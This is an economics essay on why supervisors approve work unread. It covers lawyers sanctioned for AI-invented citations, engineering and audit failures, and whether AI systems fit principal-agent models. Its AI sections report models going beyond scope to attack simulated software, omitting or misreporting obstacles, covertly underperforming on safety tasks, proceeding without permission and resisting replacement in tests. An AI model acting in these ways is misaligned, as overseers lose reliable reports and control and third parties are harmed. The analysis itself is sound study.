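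The call-centre experiment is less informative about resentment, because the company never announced that it was cutting the checks, so callers could not take the change as a sign of trust. A supervisor who openly tells her agents that she will check them less might get a better response from the honest ones than the company did, but she would also be telling the dishonest ones that they can get away with more. Rebitzer, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan Management Review (*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*) that an employer who trusts everyone's conscience "could get taken for a ride".

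Resentment probably matters most when the supervisor wants more than she can specify. An advisor can require a student to submit a chapter each month, but she cannot require an original one. If the requirement makes the student feel distrusted, he may deliver the chapters on time but put less thought into them. Resentment matters much less when she checks whether he has ethical clearance, because extra effort would not make a genuine approval letter any better.

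How a partner introduces the check probably matters too. If she suddenly looks up one associate's cases, she implies that she suspects him. If she picks briefs at random from the whole office, he has less reason to take it personally, and associates who would have invented a citation still face the same risk of being caught.

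## Who makes the supervisor check?

In the inspection game, the partner read briefs only because a faulty one cost her $5,000 if she signed it unread. In practice, much of that harm falls on the client and the court. They cannot see whether she read the brief, so somebody has to give her a reason to read it.

The usual way to make a supervisor check is to hold her liable for what she signs. Suppose 1% of the briefs she receives are faulty, reading a brief costs her $50 and always reveals any fault, and others later discover half of the faults she lets through. Reading is then worth the expense to her only if each discovery costs her at least $10,000, since 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50. If others discover only a tenth of the faults, each discovery must cost her at least $50,000.

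### A duty that lawyers cannot delegate

Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign. Courts judge that inquiry as of the moment of signing and by an objective standard, so a lawyer's good faith is no defence.

In June 2026, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi applied the rule to both sides of a dispute over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the papers and a local lawyer who also signed them. Both drafters used AI tools and checked nothing, and three of their filings together cited six cases that the judge could not find. One local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but had not looked at the citations. The other, Mark McClinton, had let his colleague put his signature on earlier filings that he had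 not read. He did not know that she was filing the papers at issue, and he did not read them when the court's automatic notice arrived.

Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp". She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar for discipline. She fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500, barred them from her court for two years and referred them too.

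Courts can rarely tell whether a lawyer has read the cases she cites. An invented case is an exception, because nobody can have read it. Like an error planted as a test, it exposes everyone who signed, though nobody planted it on purpose. One of the drafters, Kathryn Williams, pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for this, because a lawyer who happens to be right still hasn't made the inquiry that her signature certifies. This makes economic sense, because if courts punished only the lawyers whose unread citations led to a wrong argument, they would punish fewer lawyers and need heavier penalties to have the same effect.

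Neither side in *Withers* noticed the other's invented cases, and all four lawyers learned of the problem from the judge. Supervisors with opposed interests have more reason to check each other's work, but evidently they don't always do it.

*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* is a harsher case, because the lawyer had several warnings. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company accused of trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, spotted the errors, wrote to Feldman and then told the court. Feldman's formal explanation included a quotation from a law firm's website and attributed it to a real decision. Days before a hearing, he submitted another brief that cited an invented case. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck out Affable Avenue's papers and entered judgment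 against the company without a trial.

Failla also had to decide whether Feldman had acted in bad faith. According to the National Law Review (2026), it was enough that he knew his methods would very probably produce false citations and avoided finding out, even if he did not know the cases were false. A rule that punished only knowledge would give lawyers a reason not to check their citations.

The court entered the default judgment against Affable, which was even less able than the court to see whether its lawyer had read the cases he cited. Affable's remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) noted. Punishing the client may encourage other clients to choose their lawyers more carefully, but most clients cannot judge in advance whether a lawyer will read the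 cases he cites.

In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out each other's false citations. An award like this probably deters more than a fine of the same size, because it also pays other people to look for false citations and so makes discovery more likely.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the signer's firm should be liable too. In 1988 the appeal court in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* thought it should, because a firm that might have to pay would monitor its lawyers. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1989. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a signer takes more care if he knows he will bear the whole penalty. Justice Marshall, dissenting, saw no conflict between the two arguments and wanted judges to choose case by case. A 1993 amendment to Rule 11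 then made firms jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances. In economic terms, the amendment helps only if someone at the firm can observe what the signer does. Williams was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI software, but nobody seems to have stopped her from ignoring it.

### Do sanctions make lawyers check?

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

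Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, shows a fall from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before, despite the sanctions, but have fewer invented citations to miss. The database also excludes false citations that no court has addressed, so nobody can calculate what share of unchecked filings leads to trouble.

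Many of the people in it are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 587 involved a lawyer. Only 158 of those 587 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment, counting both fines and awards of legal fees, was $3,000. The chance of a monetary sanction may be falling. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 97 monetary sanctions among 524 American cases in 2025 and 58 among 668 in 2026 up to July. Both counts include people without lawyers, and the 2026 figure may rise as courts finish with the newer cases.

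These sums are too small to make a busy lawyer read. If 1% of briefs are faulty and someone discovers every fault, which is a generous assumption, a local lawyer in *Withers* who never read the briefs would lose an average of $10 per brief to a $1,000 fine, while reading each one would cost her $50. For reading to be worthwhile, the other consequences of being caught would have to be as bad for her as losing at least another $4,000. Most lawyers would probably pay that much to avoid losing a client, reporting themselves to the bar and appearing in a published opinion, but only if they think it could happen to them.

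Some lawyers kept filing invented citations even after being caught. Kathleen Wilson, the other drafter in *Withers*, apologised to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. Aycock had not yet fined her, so this shows only that exposure and embarrassment had failed to stop her. A Pennsylvania federal judge fined another lawyer $2,500 and then $5,000 for a second offence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*. By then he had paid more than $73,000 in various sanctions, and he asked the judge for whatever would "stop me from this nonsense". The National Law Review describes a New York case in which a lawyer had let other people file papers with his court login. Even after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting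 further filings, invented citations appeared in the brief opposing the next round of sanctions.

Lawyers who still do not check after a first fine are not typical, because those who start checking do not appear in a second case. But the repeat cases suggest that, for some people, the problem is not a lack of penalties. Someone who works alone, lacks a good research service and leaves everything to the last evening may intend to check next time and still not do it.

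In Canada, 77% of 250 proceedings under review ended in a warning or no recorded sanction, and decisions about misuse of AI rose from 104 in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). These figures are a weak test of how leniency affects professionals, because 83% of the cases involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the problem.

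Judges also sign work that others have drafted. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose clerk had used an AI tool to draft an order. The order cited a nonexistent decision and statements by people who did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge's court called the errors clerical and said the draft should never have gone on the record. The appeals court could act because the parties had reason to read the order closely, whereas few people have reason to read an ordinary search warrant that way.

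### The Hyatt Regency walkways

An engineer's seal is a stronger version of the lawyer's signature. It shows builders and officials that a licensed professional takes responsibility for a set of plans, and the worst failures kill people. On July 17, 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd at a dance, killing 114 people and injuring about 200.

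The fourth-floor walkway hung from the ceiling, directly above the second-floor walkway. In the original drawings, each supporting rod ran in one piece from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and a nut under each beam of the upper walkway held up only that walkway. Long threaded rods were awkward to make and install, so the steel fabricator, Havens Steel, replaced each one with two shorter rods, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. This doubled the load on the nut under each upper beam, because it now held up both walkways.

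Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards later found that the connection could carry only about 30% of the load that the city's building code required. Havens's disastrous change had roughly halved the connection's capacity, but the original drawings were also wrong, since that design would have carried only about 60% of the required load.

Jack Gillum, the structural engineer responsible for the hotel, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project for Gillum's firm. In February 1979 Havens sent the firm its shop drawings, the detailed plans from which a fabricator makes the steel parts, which showed the two-rod arrangement. A technician reviewed them, and the firm returned them with its review stamp. Nobody had calculated whether the connection would hold. Havens thought the engineers' drawing was a finished design, while the engineers said that fabricators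 customarily design such connections. In October 1979 part of the lobby roof fell during construction, and the engineers promised to recheck the lobby's structure, but they still did not examine the rods.

Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission found Gillum and Duncan grossly negligent in 1985. The state licensing board then revoked their licences, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum was held responsible for the shop drawings even though he had not sealed them. Under the state's law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement limiting his responsibility to particular documents. The court also held that industry custom did not override that duty.

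Missouri's law was a sensible response to a real weakness of shared work. Two firms each believed that the other had designed the connection, much as one of several co-owners may hope that another has done the reading. The law made the sealing engineer responsible for everything he had not expressly excluded, including any gaps between documents. Gillum could have limited his seal, and the hotel's owner would then have known to ask who was responsible for the rest.

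But the law was already in force when Havens sent back the drawings, and still nobody did the calculation. A penalty influences a signer only to the extent that he thinks a disaster is possible, and a detail on one of dozens of routine drawings must have seemed very unlikely to kill anyone. The penalty was also limited, because an engineer can lose only his licence, savings and insurance cover, while the civil claims came to well over $100 million. When the possible harm is so much larger than anything the signer owns, liability gives him too little reason to check, and an independent recalculation before construction does more good than a heavier punishment afterwards.

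### Does signing make people more careful?

Lawyers and engineers have signed their work for so long that it is hard to know what they would do if they didn't have to. Company audits offer a comparison because Britain changed its rule on who signs them. An auditor is a kind of supervisor who examines a company's accounts on behalf of its investors. Only the audit firm used to sign the report, but for financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008, the partner in charge has had to sign as well.

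In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits before and after partners had to sign in their own names. Afterwards, companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that managers use to make profits look better, and fewer companies just reached an earnings target. Auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports, and investors' reactions suggested that they found reported earnings more informative. Audit fees also rose. These changes are what one would expect if the requirement led partners to do more work.

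The United States chose a weaker measure. For audit reports issued from January 31, 2017, firms have had to name the partner in a form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner does not have to sign anything personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the companies affected with several groups that the rule did not affect at the time, and found no convincing sign that audit quality had changed.

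The two results may both be right. Signing an opinion in their own name could make partners more careful even if being named on a form does not. American partners already faced regular inspections and a serious risk of lawsuits, so the form may have added little to what they stood to lose. Cunningham and colleagues also studied only the rule's early results, before a partner's public record could have grown long enough to matter.

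The financial crisis may also explain a good part of the improvement measured in Britain. The signature rule took effect for almost everyone at once, during the crisis, when auditors had other reasons to become stricter. Carcello and Li used comparison groups, including companies elsewhere in Europe, and still found an improvement. But the crisis did not affect every country's companies and auditors equally, so no foreign group can show exactly what British auditors would have done without the rule. Blay and colleagues studied a similar signature requirement in the Netherlands in 2014 and found no clear improvement. The signature probably had a modest effect in Britain at most.

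In experiments that Kristal and colleagues published in 2020, people did not fill in forms more honestly when they signed at the top instead of the bottom. A well-known 2012 paper had reported that they did, and several of the same researchers helped to run the later experiments, which were much larger. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that data in one of its studies were fabricated. The experiments tested honesty about one's own affairs rather than care in reviewing someone else's, but they are a reason to doubt that signing does much unless it has consequences.

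### When the agent pays the supervisor

Another reason for auditors not to look hard is that the company they examine usually pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits. It required certain industrial plants to have their emissions audited every year and to send the results to the state regulator, which could fine or close a plant. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

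*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants by lot and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors took them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

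Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, which suggests that some auditors invented them without visiting the chimney. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it did not.

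Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period. They reported truthfully on the plants assigned to them at random but kept filing false reports for the plants that had hired them. The problem was therefore their incentives, and looking for more honest auditors would not have addressed it.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. This is probably because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so a truthful report mattered most to the owners of those plants. A supervisor's check changes what agents do only if somebody acts on what she finds.

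The experiment introduced random assignment, the central pool and repeat measurements at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors did become more accurate when the bonus began in the second year. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

Tirole's theory of collusion helps explain why the combination worked. In his model, the supervisor (here, the auditor) sometimes obtains hard evidence against the agent (the plant), which she can hide but cannot forge. If hiding it saves the plant S, the plant will pay up to S for her silence, but bribes are risky and clumsy, so only a fraction k of their value reaches her. The regulator can therefore outbid the plant by paying her at least kS to reveal the evidence. If silence is worth $10,000 to the plant and half of a bribe's value is lost, the regulator must pay her at least $5,000.

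A plant that hires its auditor each year can reward the auditor without a cash bribe, because next year's contract is a legal favour, and k is close to 1. Random assignment and central payment reduced k by removing that favour. The repeat measurements and the bonus made honest reporting more profitable. A regulator could also lower S by reducing the penalties, because Becker's very heavy fines have the further drawback of raising the amount an offender will pay for silence.

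Paying the auditor for each violation she reports would be risky because she might invent evidence or threaten to. Tirole's basic model assumes she cannot invent it. Gujarat's bonus avoided this risk because it rewarded agreement with the second measurement, whether the plant had passed or failed.

Local counsel are in a similar position to the old auditors when the out-of-town firm picks them and sends them the work, as it did in the Kansas case. A court could in principle assign local counsel by lot and pay them from a common fund. But lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, so few clients would accept a stranger chosen by the court. Random citation checks by the court's own staff would be easier to arrange and would need nobody's consent.

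### Not looking as a way to avoid blame

A supervisor may avoid checking the agent's work even if the agent offers her nothing, because delegation can protect her from blame. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested this with a game in which one person could share $10 with a stranger. Some participants made the decision themselves in every round. Others chose an agent each round to make it for them, and agents earned more when more participants chose them.

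The strangers received much less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants moved to agents who had shared less, so agents who wanted business learned to share less without being ordered to. Participants and agents could each feel that the other had made the choice. A law partner is in much the same position if she always sends her urgent briefs to the fastest associate and never asks how he finds his cases so quickly.

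Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether other people accept this excuse. In their experiment, player A could give all four players 5 points each, or give 9 each to herself and player B and 1 each to the other two, or she could let B choose. One of the other two players could then pay to take points away from anyone in the group.

When A chose the unequal split herself, she received most of the punishment. When she left the choice to B and B chose the same split, B received most of it, even though A could have guaranteed everyone an equal share. The A players evidently expected this, because they delegated the choice much more often when punishment was possible.

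These were small sums among strangers in a laboratory, and everyone could see B's choice. A professional who approves unread work has an excuse that player A lacked, which makes matters worse. Player A knew exactly what she was handing over, but a supervisor who has not read a brief can truthfully say that she knew nothing about the invented cases. If she had read it, felt uneasy about a citation and signed anyway, she would not have that excuse.

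Rule 11 tries to remove that advantage by holding every signer to the same duty, and Failla's treatment of deliberate ignorance goes further. The penalties in *Withers* still resemble the laboratory result. Aycock found that the drafters had acted in bad faith. Partly because the local lawyers had not known about the AI tools, she found them merely careless and fined them less than half as much. The smaller fine is fair as a judgement of character but weaker as an incentive, because a local lawyer who never asks how her colleague did the research can expect to receive it.

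## Is an AI system an agent in the economist's sense?

Sandeep Seth was his client's agent and ChatGPT's supervisor, since its text went into the brief only if he approved it. ChatGPT was not an agent under Jensen and Meckling's definition, which requires a contract, because software cannot enter into one. Arrow's broader definition fits fairly well because Seth could not see how ChatGPT chose which cases to cite.

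The label matters less than whether the conditions behind the economists' models hold. In those models, somebody delegates a task with incomplete instructions and cannot see all of the work. The agent may not want what she wants, and checking takes her time or money. Two kinds of AI system make useful tests. A drafting assistant, such as ChatGPT as Seth used it, returns a text and does nothing else. A coding agent receives a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, and then reads files, changes code, runs tests and reports what it has done. (Computer scientists call any system that acts in pursuit of a goal an "agent", whoever it works for.)

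### Delegated tasks and incomplete instructions

Someone who changes a formula in a spreadsheet delegates only arithmetic. Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, contrast such tools with a system that someone asks to book a flight home before her daughter's recital and to move a dentist's appointment if the two clash. She sets the goal and lets the system choose the means, as users of coding agents do. A drafting assistant has less to decide, but Seth let ChatGPT make the decision that turned out to matter, the choice of cases.

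*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, to an incomplete contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent will receive for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Developers face similar obstacles when they write a reward function. They fail to anticipate some situations, decide that others are not worth the engineering effort, and want some things that nobody yet knows how to teach a system.

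People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably choose the courier, but if he spends $150 he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Likewise, nobody needs to tell an associate that the cases in a brief must exist. Had Seth asked an associate to write an order in a judge's voice, the associate would probably have asked what it was for, whereas ChatGPT wrote one without asking.

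The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model went beyond its task and completed a simulated attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This happened substantially less often when the testers said that anything they had not listed was out of scope. But the model had often identified the task's limits in its written reasoning before exceeding them, so missing instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

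### Work that the supervisor cannot see

In one respect, a coding agent is easier to observe than an associate. Its supervisor can usually get a record of every file it opened and every command it ran, whereas no law firm records which cases an associate has read. But the record may be very long, and it does not fully explain the agent's choices. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three things that remain hidden. Whoever delegated the task may never see the system's context window, the limited stretch of text it works from. Nobody can readily interpret the huge number of parameters on which its behaviour depends. And its reasoning may be hidden, or it may give an explanation that it composed afterwards.

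OpenAI's November 2026 tests of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, give an example of what Arrow called hidden information. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend. But OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's fuller safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, described the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

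Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move customer records to a new database, and one of the files is missing. The agent moves the others and reports that it has finished. She could read every line of the new code and find nothing wrong, because the fault is that the report doesn't mention the missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced such omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Model makers can therefore fix part of the problem by specifying what a report should contain, much as the testers did by specifying the scope of a task.

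Sometimes the agent does not have the missing information either. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the session. Information can also be lost during long tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, models have usually continued from a summary when a session outgrows the context window, and each summary can omit why an earlier fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes to reduce this loss. An associate can normally explain why he abandoned an argument, even if he chooses to lie about it. A coding agent may give a fluent but baseless explanation, so questioning it is a weaker check than questioning a person.

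### Diverging aims and costly checks

Seth saved himself time by not looking up the cases, but ChatGPT had no time of its own to save. An AI system's aims diverge from its user's because training may reward something slightly different from what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a reward function may be right in the situations its designers considered and wrong in others. It may also favour whatever is easy to measure, as when the partner rewarded neat formatting. A developer can easily count the tests that a coding agent's program passes, but it is harder to score whether the agent frankly reported what went wrong.

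Fixing one fault can make another worse. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined than earlier ones to slacken when a task became difficult, but that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. In some tests it also misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). An employer might see much the same change after offering a cautious worker a large bonus for finishing jobs.

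It is often hard to tell what purpose such behaviour serves. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra closely matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. In earlier safety work, the model had reported obstacles that did not exist. This resembles an employee secretly doing the bare minimum, but Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy. He thought the model might treat the tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them.

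A supervisor can decide how much of an AI system's work to read without settling what the system wants. She needs only an estimate of congruence (α), which she can get from the system's past work. Aghion and Tirole's account of how much a supervisor checks therefore applies to an AI system as well as to a student. She has less reason to check a system that usually finds a good answer and usually picks what she would have picked.

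Aghion and Tirole's account of the student's effort does not carry over to AI. The student works harder when his advisor is busy, but ChatGPT does not look harder for real cases when a lawyer is short of time, so nothing makes up for an overloaded supervisor's absence. Their argument that some overload is good therefore fails for AI, although supervisors still have the same reasons not to read the work.

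Checking takes effort with both kinds of system. Running a program's tests may take seconds, but they reveal only the faults somebody thought to test for. Looking up eleven legal authorities takes as long when a machine supplied them as when an associate did. A machine also produces drafts much faster than anyone can read them, so a supervisor can easily ask for more than she can check.

### Do abler agents make delegation worse?

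If AI systems resemble other agents, the economics of delegation might show how much people stand to lose by relying on very capable ones. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals until these no longer match what people want. Some systems would also seek influence for its own sake, and people would gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson thought the economics of delegation was reassuring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he replied that Christiano's scenario would require agency failures far larger than any in the economic literature.

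Hanson expected the losses from delegation to grow roughly in line with its benefits. If AI systems do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much to imperfect agency and still gain overall. Economists have identified many factors that make agency harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are difficult to replace or can coordinate with each other. Hanson pointed out that intelligence is not among them. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are usually modest. He also gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

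But the same models usually assume that the principal is also perfectly rational and knows everything the agent could do. Economists have rarely studied agents more capable than their principals. A small change in who knows what can also lead to a very different contract, so modest losses in a model of sales staff are weak evidence about AI systems. And most models assume that courts will enforce the contract, much as laws and other adults keep a child monarch's clever ministers in check.

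Christiano's fear also does not depend on a huge loss in any one task. Agents may earn agency rents, which are gains beyond what the principal would have to pay if she could see everything. If AI systems accumulated even modest rents, they might eventually have a lot of influence. Principal-agent models can help estimate the size of the rents, but they leave out what agents later do with them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the principal knows what could go wrong. Suppose an AI system replaces the student in the earlier model, with α at 0.6 and the advisor's effort costs unchanged (c = 2). The advisor thinks she would lose 1 unit from an unwanted project. Approving a project unread therefore seems to be worth 0.2 on average, so she signs whatever she has not managed to study.

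| Her net payoff | System finds out what the projects are worth 40% of the time | System finds out 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted projects cost 1, as she believes | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Unwanted projects really cost 3 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

A more capable system benefits her if she is right about the cost, as Hanson would expect, but leaves her worse off if she is wrong, because it brings her more proposals that she should have refused. If she had known the true cost, she would have refused every proposal she did not understand and received 0.25 with either system.

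So an agent's greater ability hurts only a principal who misjudges what she is approving, and standard models exclude that mistake by assumption. Hanson can fairly ask his opponents to show that the mistake is likely. It is probably unlikely with a routine letter, because the supervisor knows how a letter can go wrong. It is more likely when a system can do things its supervisor hasn't thought of, such as attacking someone else's software to finish a task.

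### Good enough for which tasks?

Few people would delegate anything if they insisted on an agent who shared all their aims. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how much misalignment a rational principal should accept when she is unsure of the agent's values and beliefs.

In one of their examples, the world is in state A or state B, and the principal thinks each is equally likely. She must choose between a bet that pays 1 in A and loses 1 in B, and another that does the reverse. If she chooses for herself, she expects to gain nothing. An agent with the same values is 80% confident of A when A is true and 90% confident of B when B is true, so it always picks the winning bet, and she gains 1 by delegating. Even if the agent's values differed somewhat from hers, she might still benefit from delegating because the agent has better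 information.

To delegate a limited set of tasks to an agent, a person need only expect to do better on average by delegating. The standard is much higher if she would let the agent make any decision at all. Even if they share the same values, she must trust its judgement completely, so that whenever she learns that it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, they must also be almost perfectly aligned.

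A supervisor who signs everything her coding agent produces is acting as if it met the higher standard. If she reads every change to the payment system but lets the agent correct spelling in the documentation without review, she needs to trust it only with the spelling. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may also face decisions that its principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Its record on the principal's usual tasks is then a poor guide to how it will handle them. Their model assumes two ideally rational decision-makers, so it sets a standard for delegation and does not predict how people or AI systems will behave.

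### What replaces the penalty?

In the inspection game, the associate behaved because the partner might catch him, which would cost him $900 in bonus and standing (F). Cheong and colleagues observe that an AI system has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. It has no career to damage by inventing a case, so something other than F has to keep it from doing so.

Retraining comes closest. Suppose that when a developer trains a drafting assistant, inventing a case scores 100 points more than careful work if the graders miss it and 900 points less if they catch it. On average, inventing cases scores better whenever the graders catch fewer than 10% of them. The threshold is the same as for the associate, but it applies even if the assistant doesn't fear being caught, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

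A developer has some advantages over the partner. It can make the penalty as large as it likes, since the penalty can't bankrupt anyone, and it can build a fixed rate of checks into the training program, which solves the commitment problem. But no penalty discourages a fault the graders never detect. Real training is also less tidy than this calculation, and a system may behave differently in situations its training did not cover.

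Users can also withdraw permissions. After one bad mistake, a company might stop a coding agent from deleting files or sending emails. This reduces the harm that can result when someone approves the agent's work without reading it, but it does not deter the agent.

The remaining possibility is to hold a person or a company liable. Users already bear much of this liability, as the Kansas lawyers did. Developers' liability is less settled, because agency law is built around one principal and one agent who has agreed to act for her. With AI, one company may train a model, another may run it and a third may build it into a product before the user adds her own instructions. Outsiders can interfere too. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details because someone who did not own the system made an urgent request.

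It may be impossible to prove whose decision caused an accident. The law often makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but courts decide what counts as "at work" using factors such as personal motives, which make little sense for software. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain harms, or a presumption against whichever party controls the evidence. They want responsibility to rest with whoever can best manage the risk. For invented citations, the developer might be responsible for how often its system produces them, and the lawyer for not looking them up.

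### Copies and chains

A law firm's associates have different habits, so one may notice what another misses. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so their weaknesses are largely the same even though their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Five co-owners who each had a 10% chance of spotting the answer did much better together, but five copies that notice exactly the same things still have only a 10% chance between them. A lawyer who asks a second copy of the same assistant to check the first may gain much less than she expects.

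Shared weaknesses also make each discovery more useful. A partner who catches one associate inventing a case learns little about the others, but if she catches an AI drafting assistant doing it, every firm that uses the same model has a reason to check for the same problem, and the developer may be able to correct all the copies at once.

AI systems also increasingly delegate to each other. One model supervises several others, dividing a task among them and combining their answers. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should treat such arrangements as principal-agent problems if the models hold different information and have conflicting goals. The first condition is easy to accept because each model receives only part of the task. The evidence for conflicting goals includes simulated tests in which models acted against their instructions when they faced replacement, but it is less clear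 how often this happens in ordinary work.

Rauba and colleagues also hope to borrow economists' remedies. Monitoring models better and testing which ones are reliable do not require the models to have preferences. But a bonus changes a model's behaviour only if training has made the model respond to it.

### The company that sells the system

The company behind an AI system is an agent in the strict sense. It makes a contract with its customers, wants their money and can lose their business. Customers often have no good way to see how much work the company did for the price.

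Many AI services charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model produces. The customer sees only the output and the bill, while the company sees the whole process and could report more tokens than the model used. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as moral hazard and proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence across bills until it can detect the misreporting. Customers would struggle to notice overcharging by themselves, because the number of tokens a model uses for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between attempts, according to a finding cited by Cheong and colleagues.

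The seller's interests conflict with the buyer's even when the seller counts tokens honestly. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that a seller who charges by the token gains from long answers and needless reasoning, and can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. They study a contract that instead pays the seller a share r of the value of the result. Under this contract, the seller chooses the model and the number of tokens, and the buyer can see neither.

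In their model, more tokens improve the result by less and less, up to a ceiling M for each AI model. The seller will not use a model at all unless its share exceeds a threshold τ, which is higher for models that cost more to run relative to what they achieve. If the seller chooses the most profitable number of tokens, the result has an accuracy of

M(1 − τ/r).

Suppose a cheap model has a ceiling of 60% and a threshold of 0.04, while a strong one has a ceiling of 90% and a threshold of 0.09. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth one unit to the buyer.

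| Seller's share (r) | Model the seller chooses | Accuracy | Seller's profit | Value the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48% | 5.7 | 38.4 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52% | 10.8 | 36.4 |
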